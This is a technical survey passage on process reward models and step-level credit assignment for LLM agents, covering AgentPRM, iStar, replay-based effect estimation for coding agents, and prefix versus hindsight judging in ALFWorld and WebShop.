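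None of these studies tested a separate prover on an agent that uses tools, and the mathematical results may not carry over. A prover can resume a written solution from any line, but to take over from a coding or web agent it needs the files, accounts and pages as the agent left them. The best prover strength may also differ. A mistake in a written solution barely lowers a very strong prover's success rate, because the prover can correct it. But even a very strong prover could not recall an email or restore a deleted database without a backup, so its success rate would fall sharply after such an action. A strong prover might therefore be good at detecting irreversible harm but miss mistakes that only a weaker agent would fail to repair.

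## AgentPRM: values for agents whose behaviour keeps changing

Two systems from 2025, both called AgentPRM, adapt step values from mathematics to agents that act in an environment. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, alternates between measuring the values and improving the agent. Xi and colleagues published theirs nine months later and focused on estimating the values well from fewer runs.

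### What an environment changes

When a model solves a mathematics problem, the next state is the old text plus a new line. An agent's next state also includes the environment's reply, such as a web page or an error message, which the agent did not write and often cannot predict. Choudhury considers beam search impractical for agents because nobody can list the possible future states in advance.

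The record of a run can also leave out part of the state. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of methods for crediting steps, gives an example where the record cannot show whether an action helps or harms. Suppose an agent refreshes a page in half its runs, prompted by something the log omits, and every run succeeds. Perhaps refreshing always works, and the runs with a refresh would have failed without it. Or perhaps not refreshing always works, and a refresh would have made the other runs fail. The logs are identical in both cases, but compared with never refreshing, always refreshing raises the success rate by 50 points in the first case and lowers it by 50 in the second.

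To find out what another action would have led to, someone has to return to the same state and try it. Feeding the earlier text back to the model does not restore that state. The experiments in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) restore a separate virtual machine for every candidate action. Developers can do this with computers they control, but *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) points out that online services are hard to copy in bulk, and that a web agent may submit, delete or send something by mistake.

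Rollouts take a lot of compute even where they are safe. Zhang cites a coding set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns per task. Finishing one such run eight times from every step, as Math-Shepherd did with solutions, would take about 16,000 further turns. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) limits this by trying one alternative at no more than four steps of a coding run. The replays still raised training compute from 188 to 321 GPU-hours for the same number of original runs. The method beat ordinary training given equal time, but in a smaller test the advantage disappeared once restoring and replaying took somewhere between two and four times as long.

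Xi and colleagues argue that correctness is a poor guide to the value of an agent's intermediate steps. An agent that must log in before posting a comment has to leave the page where the comment belongs, so a necessary step can look like a mistake. Conversely, *TSR* (2026) describes a box-pushing puzzle in which a permitted move can leave the box permanently stuck. Both AgentPRM systems therefore predict whether the agent will eventually succeed.

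### Three stages, repeated

In Choudhury's system, the state is the full history of actions and observations, and an action is a piece of reasoning followed by a command. Each round begins with the current agent, π_{i−1}, and has three stages:

1. **Rollouts.** The agent attempts each training task several times. For every combination of history and action, the system averages the final results of the runs that contain it. If three runs share an action and two of them succeed, the action's value is about 0.67, ignoring discounting.
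2. **Training the reward model.** A language model learns to predict these averages from the history and the action.
3. **Improving the policy.** The agent proposes actions for histories stored in the first stage, and the reward model scores them. Training makes high-scoring actions more likely but penalises the agent for moving away from π_{i−1}.

The improved agent then makes new rollouts, and the next round begins. The third stage maximises

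average Q(s, a) − β · KL(π_i || π_{i−1})

where KL measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one, and β sets the size of the penalty.

Every run starts from the beginning, so the system never needs to restore an environment partway through. But few histories occur in more than one run. An action that occurs only once gets that run's result as its label, which is the value of the realised continuation. The reward model has to average out the luck in these labels by learning from similar steps in other runs.

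### When old values mislead a better agent

The first stage measures values under π_{i−1}, but the third stage changes the policy, so the values go out of date while the agent is learning from them. This can cause problems for the coding agent that restructures or patches with equal probability. It follows up a restructuring carefully 30% of the time, so restructuring is worth 0.355, while patching is worth 0.60.

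With exact values, the best policy under the penalty is

π_i(a | s) ∝ π_{i−1}(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a) / β)

With β = 0.25, the first round raises the rate of careful follow-up from 30% to 93%, because careful follow-up has a value of 0.95 and careless follow-up only 0.10. It also lowers the rate of restructuring from 50% to 27%, because the old values are higher for the patch. The agent's chance of success rises from 48% to 68%.

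Restructuring is now worth 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.93 = 0.89, but the reward model still scores it at 0.355. The table compares the results of measuring the values again after each round with those of keeping the first set.

| After round | Measured again: restructures | Measured again: succeeds | First values kept: restructures | First values kept: succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 68% | 27% | 68% |
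| 2 | 54% | 79% | 12% | 64% |
| 3 | 83% | 89% | 5% | 62% |

The agent's average score under the old values keeps rising while its success rate falls. This is consistent with the policy improvement theorem, which guarantees that exact old values never take the agent below its original 48% success rate, but not that it stays at the best rate it has reached. The same decline can happen within a single round if the penalty is too weak. As the penalty's weight β approaches zero, the agent always patches and succeeds 60% of the time.

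Choudhury gives a related reason for keeping the agent close to its predecessor. The reward model becomes less accurate on behaviour unlike the runs it was trained on. In one experiment, success fell from 82% to 70% after 400 training steps while the reward model's scores kept rising. Choudhury was investigating whether too few rollouts cause this, and the experiment does not show how much stale values contributed. Training several reward models on different parts of the data did not reveal the problem, because all their scores rose together.

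### Results in a household game

Choudhury tested the system in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does chores such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The agent and the reward model were both versions of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and the agent first learned from example runs. The table gives the agent's success rate on 134 unfamiliar games of at most 30 actions each.

| Round | Agent alone | Best of 16 proposed actions |
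|---|---|---|
| Start | 64.9% | 67.9% |
| 1 | 73.9% | 84.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 88.8% |
| 3 | 88.1% | 91.0% |

With the same prompt but no training on the game, GPT-4o succeeded 65.7% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 76.1%.

For the right-hand column, the agent proposed 16 actions at each turn and carried out only the highest-scoring one. This works even when actions can't be undone, because the agent never tries the rejected ones. After the first round, the scores came from a reward model trained on the *previous* agent's runs. They still raised the round 1 agent's success rate by more than 10 points, so values one round old can be useful. *T²PO* (2026) likewise found that training on an online shopping task stayed largely stable when some of the data came from slightly older versions of the agent.

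Factors other than the reward model also limited the first round. With the same reward model, the agent reached 82% instead of 73.9% when half the histories used in the third stage came from an expert's runs. When prompted to explore different strategies, it reached 84%. An agent that rarely reaches promising situations gets little practice in them, however accurate the scores are.

Choudhury also tried adding the advantage of a separate reference policy to the step values, much as process advantage verifiers do. With 10,000 rollouts and without this added term, success dropped from 64% to 32% before recovering. With it, training was steadier and success reached 82%, although the reference policy succeeded only 65% of the time.

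A variant called InversePRM needs expert demonstrations but no final rewards. It learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's. It reached 82.8% after one round and 86.6% after two. It appears to learn from fewer rollouts than AgentPRM, but how many fewer is unclear because the paper gives both 10,000 and 70,000 as the number behind AgentPRM's results.

### Promise and progress in one score

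Xi and colleagues' reward model produces only one number per step, an estimate of the chance of eventual success, which they call *promise*. Training accounts for progress by penalising errors in the differences between neighbouring estimates as well as in the estimates themselves.

Suppose two successive steps have true values of 0.4 and 0.6. Predictions of 0.5 and 0.7 are each wrong by 0.1, and so are predictions of 0.5 and 0.5. Only the second pair incurs an extra penalty, because it misses the progress of 0.2 between the steps. Removing this penalty lowered performance on the agent tasks. During search, AgentPRM ranks steps by promise alone, whereas process advantage verifiers add progress to the score.

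Calculating progress from the values of neighbouring steps works only in a deterministic environment. Suppose an agent opens a page that has an even chance of containing the fact it needs. The agent's chance of success will be 0.80 if the fact is there and 0.20 if not, so opening the page has a value of 0.50. An average next step should have an advantage of zero, but subtracting the two step values would give it +0.30 or −0.30, depending on what the page contained. Xi and colleagues exclude this error from their formulas by assuming deterministic transitions, but it can still occur on the open web.

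### Labels without extra rollouts

For comparison, Xi and colleagues labelled steps much as Math-Shepherd does, with one run per task and 16 rollouts from every step. Their own method makes 16 complete runs per task and never restarts from an intermediate step. It uses *temporal difference* learning, in which the model's prediction at one step helps estimate the value of the step before.

The label for a step blends the final result with the predictions at that step and later ones, in proportions set by λ = 0.95. Under the usual formula without discounting, the final result has a weight of 0.95ⁿ in the label of a step with n steps after it. In a six-step shopping task, the first step's label is therefore about 77% final result and 23% prediction. In a 20-step task, the final result makes up about 38% of the first step's label. Over many runs, these labels approximate the value of letting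 the agent itself continue from that step, but in short tasks a single lucky or unlucky run still affects them heavily.

The three tasks were WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1.18 million products; BabyAI, a grid world where an agent follows instructions; and TextCraft, where it crafts Minecraft items from recipes. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent. The last three rows use a beam search that keeps eight partial runs and tries eight actions from each. The process value model in the third row gives each step the final reward of its run. WebShop and TextCraft figures are success rates, and BabyAI figures are rewards out of 100.

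| Method | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned agent, no search | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
| Search with outcome reward model | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Search with process value model | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Search with AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

AgentPRM's lead is large on two tests and negligible on BabyAI, and each test had only 90 to 100 tasks. The search needs an environment it can copy or replay, such as a simulator. In a real shop, trying several actions from the same point could mean placing several orders.

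Producing labels from extra rollouts used 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI, yet led to slightly worse search results (70.5 and 88.3, respectively). The comparison favours the new method in two other ways, because the rollout labels were hard rather than soft and covered one original run per task instead of 16.

Xi and colleagues collected their runs from the initial fine-tuned agent and did not measure step values again as an agent improved. They used the reward model to train agents and report steadier improvement than with the other reward models, but the reward for each run was only the model's score for the last step. Hardly anything remains to be done after that step, so changes in the agent can't make its value outdated as they can for an early step. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether fixed step values can guide a changing agent.

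Fixed values can at least transfer to a different agent. Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, estimated step values from the runs of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 agent and used them to choose among complete runs. Across nine tasks, this improved the untuned version of that model by 8.8 points and a 70-billion-parameter model by 12.6. The values still distinguished good runs from bad ones for the larger agent, even though it would have acted differently after a given step than the agent used to estimate them.

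### Learning step rewards during training

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, update the reward model throughout training instead of once per round. Their method, iStar, repeats this cycle:

1. The latest agent makes several runs of each task, and a checker sorts them by final result.
2. The reward model, itself a language model, learns to make successful runs more probable and failed runs less probable, relative to the latest agent.
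3. Each action gets a step reward according to how much more probable the reward model considers it than the agent did.
4. The agent learns from a combination of the step rewards and the final results, and the cycle starts again.

The step reward is

r(a) = β · log[π_φ(a | history) / π_old(a | history)]

where π_φ is the reward model, π_old is the latest agent before the update, and β now scales the reward. The method needs no extra rollouts and no repeated states, which are rare in open-ended conversation.

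The formula does not explicitly predict the agent's later choices, but a simple case shows how it can reflect them. Suppose the reward model learns to choose actions as often as they occur in the agent's successful runs. By Bayes' rule, an action's share of those runs is its usual share multiplied by Q/V, where Q and V are the agent's own action value and state value. The step reward is then β · log(Q/V), which is positive exactly when the advantage is positive. In the bug example, patching would get a reward of 0.23β and restructuring −0.30β. If the agent became more careful, the next batch of runs would begin to correct these figures. Liu and colleagues do not prove that training reaches this result, since their proof covers the total reward of a run and not whether each step gets the right share.

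| System | Whose continuation | Source of the step value | When it is updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choudhury's AgentPRM | The agent at the start of the round | Average result of runs containing the step | Every round |
| Xi and colleagues' AgentPRM | The initial fine-tuned agent | Final result blended with later predictions | Not after the initial runs |
| iStar | Approximately the latest agent | Contrast between successful and failed runs | Throughout training |

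With a 7-billion-parameter agent, iStar succeeded on 86.5% of WebShop tasks. The same training algorithm without step rewards reached 77.4%. GiGPO, which compares actions taken in identical states, reached 84.1%, and the gap between it and iStar is well within the variation between training runs. On VisualSokoban, a box-pushing puzzle with irreversible mistakes, iStar scored 91.7%, against 86.3% without step rewards and 85.9% for GiGPO. In simulated conversations, scores rose by 0.14 and 0.48 on a ten-point scale, or about 2% and 7%, though Liu and colleagues report these gains as 14% and 48%.

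Liu and colleagues argue that a fixed reward model may misjudge actions it has not seen. They cite Choudhury's system as an example, although it retrains its reward model every round. They did not test iStar with its reward model frozen or updated less often. PRIME, a competing method, also updates its reward model throughout training but scores individual tokens (pieces of words). It reached 81.5% on WebShop, so iStar's lead over it cannot come from updating the reward model during training alone. Liu and colleagues did not compare iStar with either AgentPRM system.

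*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses no separate reward model. It compares an agent's policy after reinforcement learning to a reference policy and uses the difference to estimate each action's advantage. Zhang treats such policy ratios and process reward models as proxies until someone checks them against what happens when an agent continues from the step.

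## Replayed coding agents: which step changed the outcome

Developers can sometimes measure a step's effect directly instead of predicting its value. They can return an agent to an earlier point in its run, change one action and see how the final result changes. He, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried this with a coding agent in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, then tested how AI judges choose the step that mattered.

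The agent was OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5. It received a bug description and had to name the files that needed changing. It could search and read the code but not edit it. The study covers 499 of these runs in 12 software projects. The correct files are those that the project's own fix changed, and the final result, Y, is the share of them that the agent named.

### The effect of replacing one action

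He and colleagues define the effect of replacing action a with action a′ at step t as

E[Y with a′ − Y with a | the history before step t]

E is the average over everything that may follow, so the effect equals Qπ(s, a′) − Qπ(s, a), the difference between the values of the two actions when the agent makes its own later choices. In the bug example, replacing the patch with restructuring has an effect of 0.355 − 0.60 = −0.245.

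Replaying an agent from the same history isolates the effect of its next action. A language model picks its action partly at random, and when the history is the same, only the random draw determines which action it takes. As in a medical trial that assigns patients to treatments at random, any systematic difference in later results is therefore an effect of the action. Comparing separate runs would not isolate this effect, because an agent may restructure code more often when a bug is hard, which would make restructuring look worse than it is.

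The argument holds only if the log contains everything that influenced the agent and the environment always responds to the same action in the same way. He et al. repeated 100 actions three times each, and each action got the same response every time. They also confirmed that Codex had never condensed its record of a run to save space, since condensing it could have hidden what the agent was working from.

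### Contributions that add up exactly

Let v_t be the expected final result once the agent has taken step t and seen the response. The researchers estimate it much as Math-Shepherd does, by averaging the results of several replays from that point, but the agent itself finishes the task. A step's contribution is v_t − v_{t−1}. In the sum over all T steps, every value between the first and the last cancels:

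(v₁ − v₀) + (v₂ − v₁) + … + (v_T − v_{T−1}) = v_T − v₀ = Y − v₀

Suppose the coding agent that restructures half the time does so, follows up carefully and succeeds.

| Event | Expected result afterwards | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.4775 | |
| The agent restructures | 0.355 | −0.1225 |
| It follows up carefully | 0.95 | +0.595 |
| The tests pass | 1 | +0.05 |

The contributions add up to 0.5225, which is 1 − 0.4775. Restructuring counts against the agent even in a successful run, because this agent usually follows up badly. The last 0.05 is luck. He et al. separate luck from choice in the same way, by splitting each contribution into the effect of the action, relative to the agent's usual behaviour, and the effect of what the environment returned.

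The exact sum doesn't show that the individual values are accurate, because the intermediate values cancel whatever they are. It doesn't guarantee a fair division between the steps either. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tests a simulated agent that fails only if two separate steps both go wrong. The paper's figures imply that each goes wrong 30% of the time. The chance of success is 0.91 at the start, 0.70 after the first mistake and 0 after the second, so the first mistake accounts for 0.21 of the loss and the second for 0.70, although the two are equally necessary for the failure. Shah instead uses the Shapley value, which averages a step's effect over every order in which the steps could be considered. This gives each mistake 0.455, and Shah's estimates from replays were 0.44 and 0.45.

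Shah also describes how simpler replay methods can blame the wrong step. Suppose only the last of three steps matters, it goes wrong half the time, and the recorded run failed. If a researcher redraws the first step and lets the agent continue, the run succeeds half the time because the last step is redrawn too, but the first step appears to have caused the failure. Comparing replays from before and after each step avoids this mistake, because the chance of success stays at 0.5 until the last step. Shah's own remedy is to blame the latest step at which a redraw still changes the result.

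Deleting a step and keeping the rest of the recorded run shows only whether the step was necessary for that run to succeed. *TrajEvolve* (2026) does this with a household agent that has to put a clean knife on a side table, and removing any one of six steps makes the run fail. Some of those steps might have almost no effect if the agent could choose its later actions after the deletion, because an agent that had not yet gone to the countertop could go there next.

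### When the agent always picks the same action

Replays give no information about actions that the agent never tries. He et al. replayed ten decision points from three runs, four to six times each, and at five of them the agent made the same choice every time. An action the agent always takes has an advantage of zero, but replacing it could still matter a great deal. For example, if an agent always patches, patching has an advantage of zero even if restructuring would lower its chance of success by 0.245.

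At these points the researchers insert a different action, one that looks at a related part of the code or opens a correct file. They run it, add its real output to the record and let the agent continue. They never make up an output, because that would test the effect of false information instead of the effect of an action.

However, the inserted actions and the ordinary replays measure different quantities. An ordinary contribution compares a step with the agent's average behaviour, while an insertion compares it with one particular alternative. As printed, the two formulas also have opposite signs. A helpful step gets a positive contribution from ordinary replays, but the formula for insertions is positive when the replacement does better. Mixing the two kinds of estimate therefore breaks the exact sum. And when the replacement opens a correct file, it gives the agent part of the answer,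 so the estimate reflects the value of a good hint that this agent might never have thought of.

Much of the work on debugging agents looks for such replacements. *CausalFlow* (2026) searches a failed run for a step whose replacement makes the rerun succeed. *DoVer* (2025) describes a common definition of a "decisive error" as a step whose correction would have led to success, and points out that this definition often fails to single out one step. An agent may make several attempts at a task, each with its own decisive error.

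### No detectable effects with eight replays

He and colleagues estimated effects at 190 points, five evenly spaced in each of 38 runs, by replaying the agent eight times from each point. That makes 1,520 replays, though the study used 1,901 replays and 12.7 hours in total.

Ten of the 190 effects (5.3%) were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce nine or ten. None remained significant after the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is meant to limit the expected share of false positives among the reported effects to 10%.

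This correction is hard to pass with so few replays per estimate. A single effect out of 190 survives only if its p-value is below 0.10/190, or about 0.0005. If each replay simply succeeded or failed, a step that cut the successes from seven in eight to none would have a p-value of about 0.0014 on Fisher's exact test, so it would not survive by itself. Smaller effects were unlikely to be detected even before correction. When about half the replays succeed, it takes roughly 60 replays on each side of the step to detect a change of 25 percentage points four times out of five.

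The task also left little to detect, because Codex named every correct file in 94% of the 499 runs, and at about half the points the replays all gave the same result. The estimates were also coarse. With only five points in a run of about 20 steps, each estimate covered several steps, so a helpful step and a harmful one in the same stretch could cancel out.

The result therefore shows that eight replays per point could not identify which steps mattered in these runs. He and colleagues accept that some steps may still have mattered, but they argue that more replays alone probably wouldn't solve the problem, because the uncertainty comes from the task rather than the step. Their evidence is that replays of some tasks vary much more than replays of others. After they adjusted for the average result, the task accounted for 64% of the differences in how much replays varied, compared with 20% when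 they shuffled the data. The position of the step and the tool it used explained almost none of these differences.

That argument is weaker than the null result, because a step has an effect if it changes the *average* result, which can happen without any pattern in how widely the results vary. Part of the difference between tasks may also come from the scoring. With two correct files, the only possible scores are 0, 0.5 and 1. A longer list of correct files allows finer scores, which can vary less around the same average.

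Noisy estimates are less of a problem in training. Li and colleagues train coding agents on replays. In one of their examples, the agent read a test file and succeeded, but failed in a single replay where it read the documentation instead. Training gave reading the test file an advantage of 1. They caution that one such pair does not establish what the action contributed. Errors in these estimates can average out over thousands of updates, but not when a developer wants to know why one run failed.

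### Replays where success is in doubt

Replays can find large effects if researchers choose suitable tasks and concentrate their effort. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on the open model Qwen3.6-27B try to fix 150 real software bugs eight times each. The agent fixed 77 bugs every time and never fixed 28. The researchers studied failed runs only from the 21 bugs that the agent fixed two to six times, because a step had room to change the outcome in those cases.

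They replayed the agent eight times from about every fifth step, then located the biggest drops in success more precisely with up to 32 replays on each side. This took 15,576 replays for 47 runs, or about 331 per run. In one run, the agent had just read the part of a plotting program that contained the fault, and 9 of 32 replays from that point succeeded. At the next step, it decided that the problem lay elsewhere and searched for a different part of the code. None of the 32 replays from there succeeded. The search command was harmless in itself, but the agent had adopted the wrong diagnosis at that step.

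In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half the loss, so these failures had no clear turning point. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on curves like those they had measured, it found the exact step with the biggest drop only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. They consider it more reliable to ask when a run became almost hopeless.

They also asked four OpenAI models to read each failed run and mark the first mistake. At 64 of the 95 marked steps tested, the estimated chance of success did not fall. The models may still have been right to call those steps mistakes, because some came when the agent already had almost no chance of success, and a small drop could easily go unnoticed with 16 replays on each side of a step. But by the researchers' calculation, restarting the agent at a model's mark would lower its success rate on these tasks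 by 3 to 8 points, while restarting once a fresh attempt was clearly worth more than continuing would raise it from 44% to 57%. When they actually restarted the agent at those points, it succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 26% if it had continued.

### What later steps do to a judgement

A judge that reads a finished run sees the consequences of each step, which can bias an estimate of the step's effect. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard, and it begins each one with a good or a poor search, chosen at random. It succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones, regardless of the search. It later has to backtrack unless the task was easy and the search was good.

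| First search | Success in all runs | Success in runs with backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 60% | 30% |
| Poor | 60% | 60% |

The search has no effect on success, but among runs with backtracking, those with a poor search appear to succeed twice as often. If the agent backtracked after a good search, the task must have been hard, whereas backtracking can follow a poor search even on an easy task. Statisticians call this *collider bias* because two causes, the search and the task's difficulty, converge on one effect, backtracking.

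Controlling for later steps can also hide an earlier step's real effect. Suppose a good search leads the agent to the right file, and opening that file leads to success. Someone who compares only runs in which the agent opened the file will find that the search adds nothing. This shifts credit and blame towards the end of a run, whereas collider bias can shift them in either direction.

He et al. tested for a shift in the position of the step a judge chooses, using 70 runs, 19 of them failures. GPT-5.5 picked one step from each run after seeing the whole run and its result, and one after seeing only the first part without the result. With the whole run visible, it chose a later step in 59 runs, the same step in ten and an earlier one in one. The average position moved from 21.4% of the way through the run to 75.1%, a shift of 53.7 percentage points. The researchers repeated the test on 23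 of the runs with two Qwen models, which shifted by 43 and 39 points, compared with 53 for GPT-5.5 on the same runs.

According to the appendix, He and colleagues showed the judge the first 60% of the run and asked it to choose a step from that, rather than showing it each step with only that step's history. The judge could not pick anything from the last 40%, so some of the shift was built into the comparison. A judge that chose steps at random would average 50% of the way through a whole run and 30% when it saw only the first part, a shift of 0.20 without any bias. If the steps that matter tend to come late, as when an agent finally opens the right file, even a perfect judge would shift by more than 0.20.

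He and colleagues had noticed a similar flaw in an earlier design, which cut each run just before the step they had identified through replays. Cutting every run at 60% made the cut independent of the replays but did not remove the limit. The judge with the shorter view still had some hindsight, because when it picked a step 21% of the way through, it had already read the next 39% of the run.

The shift is much larger than random choice would produce, and the two choices also fall at different points in what the judge could see, about 36% and 75% of the way through. Later information may well have affected the verdicts, but the size of that effect is unknown. A fairer test would let both judges choose only from the first 60% and show just one of them the rest. It would also vary the later steps and the final result separately, since the experiment withheld both together.

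A judge that sees a whole run does not always favour its later steps. Shen and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 complete failed runs and asked for the *earliest* error, and its marks had a median position 39% of the way through. The question may therefore matter as much as what the judge can see. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) found that hindsight can also help a judge recognise useful early actions in household tasks.

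When the judge in He and colleagues' experiment could see the whole run, 90% of the steps it chose opened or revealed a correct file, compared with 41% of all steps. It also favoured the later steps of this kind. Such steps are clearly relevant to the task, but they may not have changed the result, because the agent might have found the file a moment later anyway.

### The same step with and without a summary

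The way a developer presents evidence can change a step's apparent value, even when the judge, the step and the evidence stay the same. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Agent Step Value*, studied an agent that answered 100 biomedical questions using the research database PubMed, with 11 steps per question. After the runs, a language model scored how strongly the evidence before and after each step supported the correct answer out of four options. The score was the log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. A step's value was the score after it minus the score before.

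This measure in effect evaluates each point in the run as if the run had stopped there and someone had to answer from the evidence so far. It does not forecast what the agent will do next, so a good plan would get little credit until the agent had carried it out.

Zhang and Li scored every step in two ways. The direct method gave the model only the evidence, while the other also gave it a summary that a language model had written from the same material. Their invented example shows how the two methods can disagree about a step that retrieves a document, with the equivalent probabilities in brackets.

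| What the scoring model sees | Before retrieval | After retrieval | Value of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | −0.2 (45%) | +0.4 (60%) | +0.6 |
| Evidence and summary | +0.5 (62%) | +0.1 (52%) | −0.4 |

The summary causes a problem only if it affects one score more than the other, since raising both by the same amount would not change the step's value.

In the real data, the two methods disagreed about whether a step had helped or hurt in 48.3% of comparisons. When Zhang and Li repeated the same method on the same step, the sign changed only 0.3% of the time, so random variation in the scoring model cannot explain the disagreement. In about 300 of the 975 steps with complete scores, the methods gave opposite signs even though both values exceeded 0.2 in magnitude, so not all the disagreements were about negligible changes. The disagreements went in both directions about equally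 often, which means the summaries did not simply make every step look worse.

For retrieval steps, Zhang and Li found a likely cause. Before the agent had retrieved anything, 97 of 100 summaries already claimed that at least one of the specific answers had support. Such claims can raise the score before the retrieval, leaving less room for the document to improve it. When Zhang and Li told the summary writer to use only what the evidence explicitly contained, the unsupported claims disappeared. In the 65 cases where the agent found a document, the average value of retrieving it rose from −1.9 to +3.9.

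The summaries in this follow-up could be four times as long as those in the main experiment, and Zhang and Li did not check the shorter ones for unsupported claims, so the same cause may not account for the 48.3%. All the runs came from one agent and one kind of task. Zhang and Li do not claim that either method measures what a step caused. But a developer who used these values as training rewards could reward or punish the same retrieval depending on whether the scoring model had read a summary.

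## Household tasks: judging before and after the ending is known

A judge that reads a finished run can see where each step led, which may correct or distort its opinion of that step. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* compares *prefix judging*, in which the judge sees only the history up to a step, with *hindsight judging*, in which it also sees the rest of the run. The researchers also train agents on each kind of score to see which improves them more.

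Their judges are *decision models*, which cost little to run because they answer a question with a choice or a number instead of text. The main one is JEV, from TypeSafe AI. For comparison, the researchers tested two other decision models, from Perplexity and OpenAI, and two general language models, one of which they queried in two different ways. The agents work in ALFWorld, the text game of household chores, and WebShop, the simulated online shop.

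### Putting the mug away cold

The researchers first let the models choose the actions themselves. Some chores have two parts that must happen in order, such as heating a mug before putting it away. JEV completed 14.7% of these, compared with 70.8% of chores that involved placing two objects in either order. In many failures, the model put the object down without heating, cleaning or cooling it.

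The models could identify the missing step. The researchers collected 116 situations in which the agent stood at the destination, holding an object it had not yet treated. JEV gave 63.8% of its probability to putting the object down and only 14.6% to actions that led towards treating it. When the researchers removed the placement from the goal, the probability of actions that led towards treatment rose to 77.6%. Advising the models to consider dependencies between the requirements changed success rates by only −2.8 to +5.2 points.

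The game continues after an agent puts a cold mug in the cabinet. If the agent acts optimally from there, it takes the mug out, heats it and puts it back, so the mistake adds only a few moves. But JEV completed the chore from only 19% of these situations, so for an agent like JEV the same mistake often leads to failure.

### Two views and two questions

The researchers paired each of two views of a run with each of two questions for judging its actions. The prefix view ends with the action being judged and leaves out its result. The hindsight view shows the whole run without the success label.

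The *Value* question is how likely the agent is to complete the task in the remaining moves if it takes this action and "the same agent policy then continues". The *Progress* question is whether the action made a useful contribution to the goal. The instructions for *Progress* are to count useful progress even if the agent later fails, and not to treat a detour as useful just because the agent later succeeds.

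The correct answer to the Value question is therefore Qπ, the action's value averaged over the ways the agent itself might continue. A judge with the prefix view has to forecast what the agent will do next, while a judge with the hindsight view can report how this run ended, though one ending is not the average. The Progress question does not specify a continuation, so a judge with hindsight will probably check whether the agent later used what the action achieved.

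| | Value: will the task succeed? | Progress: did the action help? |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix | A forecast of the agent's own continuation | A guess about whether the agent will use the result |
| Hindsight | Mostly the known ending of this run | Whether this run used the result |

### Twelve moves with one mug

In one run, the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It put the mug away cold, took it out, heated it and put it back. The table gives JEV's answers to the Progress question when it was given only the prefix, the prefix and the action's immediate result, or the whole run.

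| Move | Prefix | With immediate result | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Look around | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| 2. Look around again | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 3. Go to the coffee machine | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| 4. Take the mug | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 5. Go to the cabinet | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| 6. Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 7. Take the mug out | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
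| 8. Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 9. Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| 10. Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 11. Go to the cabinet | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 12. Put the mug in the cabinet | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

When JEV judges actions from the prefix alone, it makes the same mistake as when it chooses them. It scores putting the cold mug away at 0.79 and opening the microwave at 0.20. Adding the immediate result makes this worse, because the game confirms that the mug is now in the cabinet. The score for opening the microwave rises to 0.66 when the input includes the mug being heated, and to 0.76 when it includes the whole run.

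Hindsight corrects the early placement's score much less, lowering it only to 0.60, which is still above the 0.50 for going to the microwave. *TrajEvolve* uses a stricter test, labeling steps in successful ALFWorld runs by removing them and replaying the rest. Without move 6, the command to take the mug out would do nothing, but the agent would still be holding the mug and the remaining moves would succeed. The test would so mark moves 6 and 7 as redundant, while removing the trip to the microwave would make the run fail. The test might also mark move 9 as redundant, if the game allows an agent to heat a mug without opening the microwave first.

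### Higher scores or better scores?

The broader comparison of the two views does not show that hindsight helps a judge tell good actions from bad ones, because it includes only runs that went on to succeed. The researchers scored the first action from each of the difficult situations in those runs under both views. JEV's average Progress score rose from 0.41 with the prefix to 0.59 with hindsight, and the other five models' scores rose too. These actions probably did deserve more credit, but a judge that raised the score of every action in a successful run would produce the same increase.

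The researchers recognised this problem and tested whether the judges could separate *milestones*, actions that achieve part of the goal, from *no-ops*, actions that change nothing and reveal nothing new. They used 462 runs, each containing at least one of both. All the judges had hindsight, and only the question varied. JEV's average scores were:

| Question | Milestones | Other actions | No-ops |
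|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.632 | 0.604 | 0.577 |
| Progress | 0.659 | 0.440 | 0.298 |

Within a run, milestones scored 0.36 higher than no-ops under the Progress question but only 0.05 higher under the Value question. According to the paper, the second gap is small because the Value question has the same answer for every action once the ending is visible.

That is probably most of the explanation. But even an accurate action value would separate these actions poorly, because an agent that looks around pointlessly just after heating the mug is still likely to succeed. The researchers compared the raw Value scores, though they could have taken the difference between successive scores, much as process advantage verifiers do.

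The Progress question is not very reliable either. In a run with four milestones, for example, a perfect judge would give those milestones the four highest scores. Even with hindsight and the Progress question, Perplexity's model, Decider v1.2, left 36.5% of milestones out of the top scores.

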